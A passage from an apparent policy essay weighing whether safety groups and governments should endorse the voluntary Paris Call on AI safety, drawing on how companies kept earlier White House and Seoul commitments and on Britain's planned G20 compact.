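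Several other AI safety organisations endorsed the Paris Call, including LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, and SaferAI, a French group that rates how well companies manage risk. Both have a practical reason to support it even if they agree with CeSIA about what the Call lacks. SaferAI could compare companies more fairly if those companies all published their evaluations in the same format, and LawZero's researchers could use the shared tests.

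Signing might bring better access. About 50 people took part in Macron's meeting, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a small research group rarely gets to address them together. Signatories may also have more say in the common evaluation framework, which still has to be written. But the text does not reserve that work for signatories, and Bessent's presence shows that the organisers did not require everyone they invited to sign. They needed the American government to attend more than they needed any one research group, so a small group that refused could have been less sure of being invited again.

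A voluntary agreement can also become the basis for a law. After the Seoul commitments, developers published frameworks for testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. In SB 53, California legislators noted that large developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily but reported inconsistently. They required these developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines for breaking it. Similar frameworks are part of the European code of practice. Legislators could have come up with this requirement without the voluntary frameworks, but companies had a harder time calling it unworkable once several of them were already doing it.

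A declaration signed by several governments also makes cooperation between rivals easier to defend. A developer may worry about investors or competition law if it shares details of a dangerous incident, or slows down so that others can fix a shared problem. It can cite the declaration as evidence that it is not colluding for profit. But the Paris Call does not exempt anyone from competition law, so companies would still need legal advice before agreeing to slow down together.

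The main argument for refusing weak commitments is that they could pre-empt legislation. In the experiments on private regulation, a voluntary programme reduced demand for a law most when every company in the industry took part. The Paris Call does not include Google and Meta, so it may reassure the public less than the White House accord, which includes most of the leading American developers. The accord also comes from the government that would have to sign any federal law.

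Campaigners can make a weak text look stronger by endorsing it. A minister who wants to avoid legislation can answer critics by pointing out that Bengio's organisation supports the text. An endorsement helps the minister more if the group has refused several other texts, because people will reasonably take its signature as a sign that this one is worth having. If such a group endorses a weak text, it will mislead people more than a group that signs every text it receives, whose signature is no evidence of quality.

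Refusing can protect a group's credibility, but it would not have stopped the Paris Call. Governments and companies could adopt the text without LawZero, SaferAI or CeSIA, whereas members of Congress had at least wanted the health groups' approval for the tobacco settlement. The three AI groups can therefore mainly influence how the public and legislators see the text, and what goes into the next one.

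A government that can convene its own meeting can refuse to sign somebody else's text and still take part in the next round, an option few campaign groups have. France did not join a call for human control of advanced AI that leaders from more than twenty countries issued in September 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later it hosted its own declaration, which cites the September call as part of the groundwork.

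### How well companies kept earlier promises

The value of signing depends on whether companies do what they promise. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, doubts they will. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, he says he does not object to the content of the Paris Call, but that it will never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before".

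Studies of earlier pledges partly support him. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The companies averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero. Some may have had good security that they did not describe, so the scores are better evidence about transparency than about security.

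The Seoul commitments were easier to check, because companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, the research organisation METR counted twelve with published frameworks. Mistral, which has now signed the Paris Call, was not among them.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model about three weeks before its first safety report on the model. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google said it was keeping. Even a weak promise gave critics a signed text to compare with Google's conduct, which they would not have had if the company had promised nothing.

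Companies delivered some of what they promised on testing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American AI safety institutes access to models before release, and the institutes published some of their results. This was a change from 2023, when hardly any government had the staff to test such models. But companies still decided which models to share and for how long, and an institute with a few days of access cannot find every serious problem.

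These results suggest discounting a voluntary promise heavily, but not to zero. Suppose a pledge would bring 10 units of benefit if companies kept all of it, but they keep only half, and would have done a third of that half anyway. Signing then adds about 3.3 units. If a binding law would bring 40 units, signing is a mistake when it lowers the chance of that law by more than about eight percentage points. If signing raises the chance, as the Seoul frameworks may have done in California, even a poorly kept pledge is worth having.

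Governments can influence these numbers in a way that campaigners cannot. The Paris Call commits its signatories to comply with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. This commitment requires nothing where no such standards exist, so a government can strengthen it by adopting strict ones. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it is not yet clear how the commitments will be enforced. Canada and Britain can help settle that by deciding what their own regulators will require.

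### Signing while stating what is missing

A signatory can endorse a text and publish a list of what it leaves out. The experiments on carbon taxes give some reason to think this would reduce pre-emption, since the green energy plan no longer weakened support for the tax once participants knew how little the plan would achieve. A group that signs the Paris Call could explain that the text contains no limit on acceptable risk and no penalty for breach. But the explanation has to reach the people who hear about the signature, and newspapers are likely to report who signed a declaration and less likely to cover a two-page note of reservations.

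Conditional support can also change the text before it becomes final. In July 2024 Anthropic sent California legislators a list of amendments and said it would support SB 1047 if they made them. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, adopted several, and in August the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amendments made the bill less strict, and Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway, but legislators knew which changes Anthropic wanted. Britain told other governments much less about what it wanted when it asked for "practical clarity" in 2025.

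The most useful reservations are specific enough for others to check. For the Paris Call, a signatory could ask for a working public repository and a first set of comparable evaluations within a year, and for shared limits on risk after that. It could also promise to withdraw its name if companies do not deliver. Withdrawing carries no legal penalty, since the text is voluntary, but the signatory might lose its access, so the others may doubt the threat. A published deadline makes the threat more believable because the signatory would embarrass itself by letting the deadline pass without acting.

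Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, gives it a natural date for such a review. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at that year's summit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his aims, which include human control over AI systems, prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on how developers manage risk. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards for discussion before the summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the summit's dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, a little over a year after the Paris Call.

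The American position will matter more in Manchester than in Paris because the G20 works by consensus. One member can block a text or insist on weakening it, whereas Macron could publish a declaration with whoever was willing to sign. According to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), Trump rejects global AI rules, so Britain may have to choose between a weak compact that includes the United States and a stronger one that does not. If the talks fail, Britain can fall back on the Paris Call. Companies that have signed the Call would also find it hard to object to a compact that repeats their own promises.

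Reservations do little good when a text would take away an existing right or power. If Blackburn had voted for the moratorium and published her doubts about it, Tennessee would still have had to choose between enforcing its law and receiving the broadband money. Campaigners should check a weak text for clauses that do this, such as a ban on stricter state laws or immunity from lawsuits, and refuse to endorse it until negotiators remove them. The Paris Call contains no such clause, so governments that sign it can still pass stricter laws and campaign groups that sign it can still ask for them.
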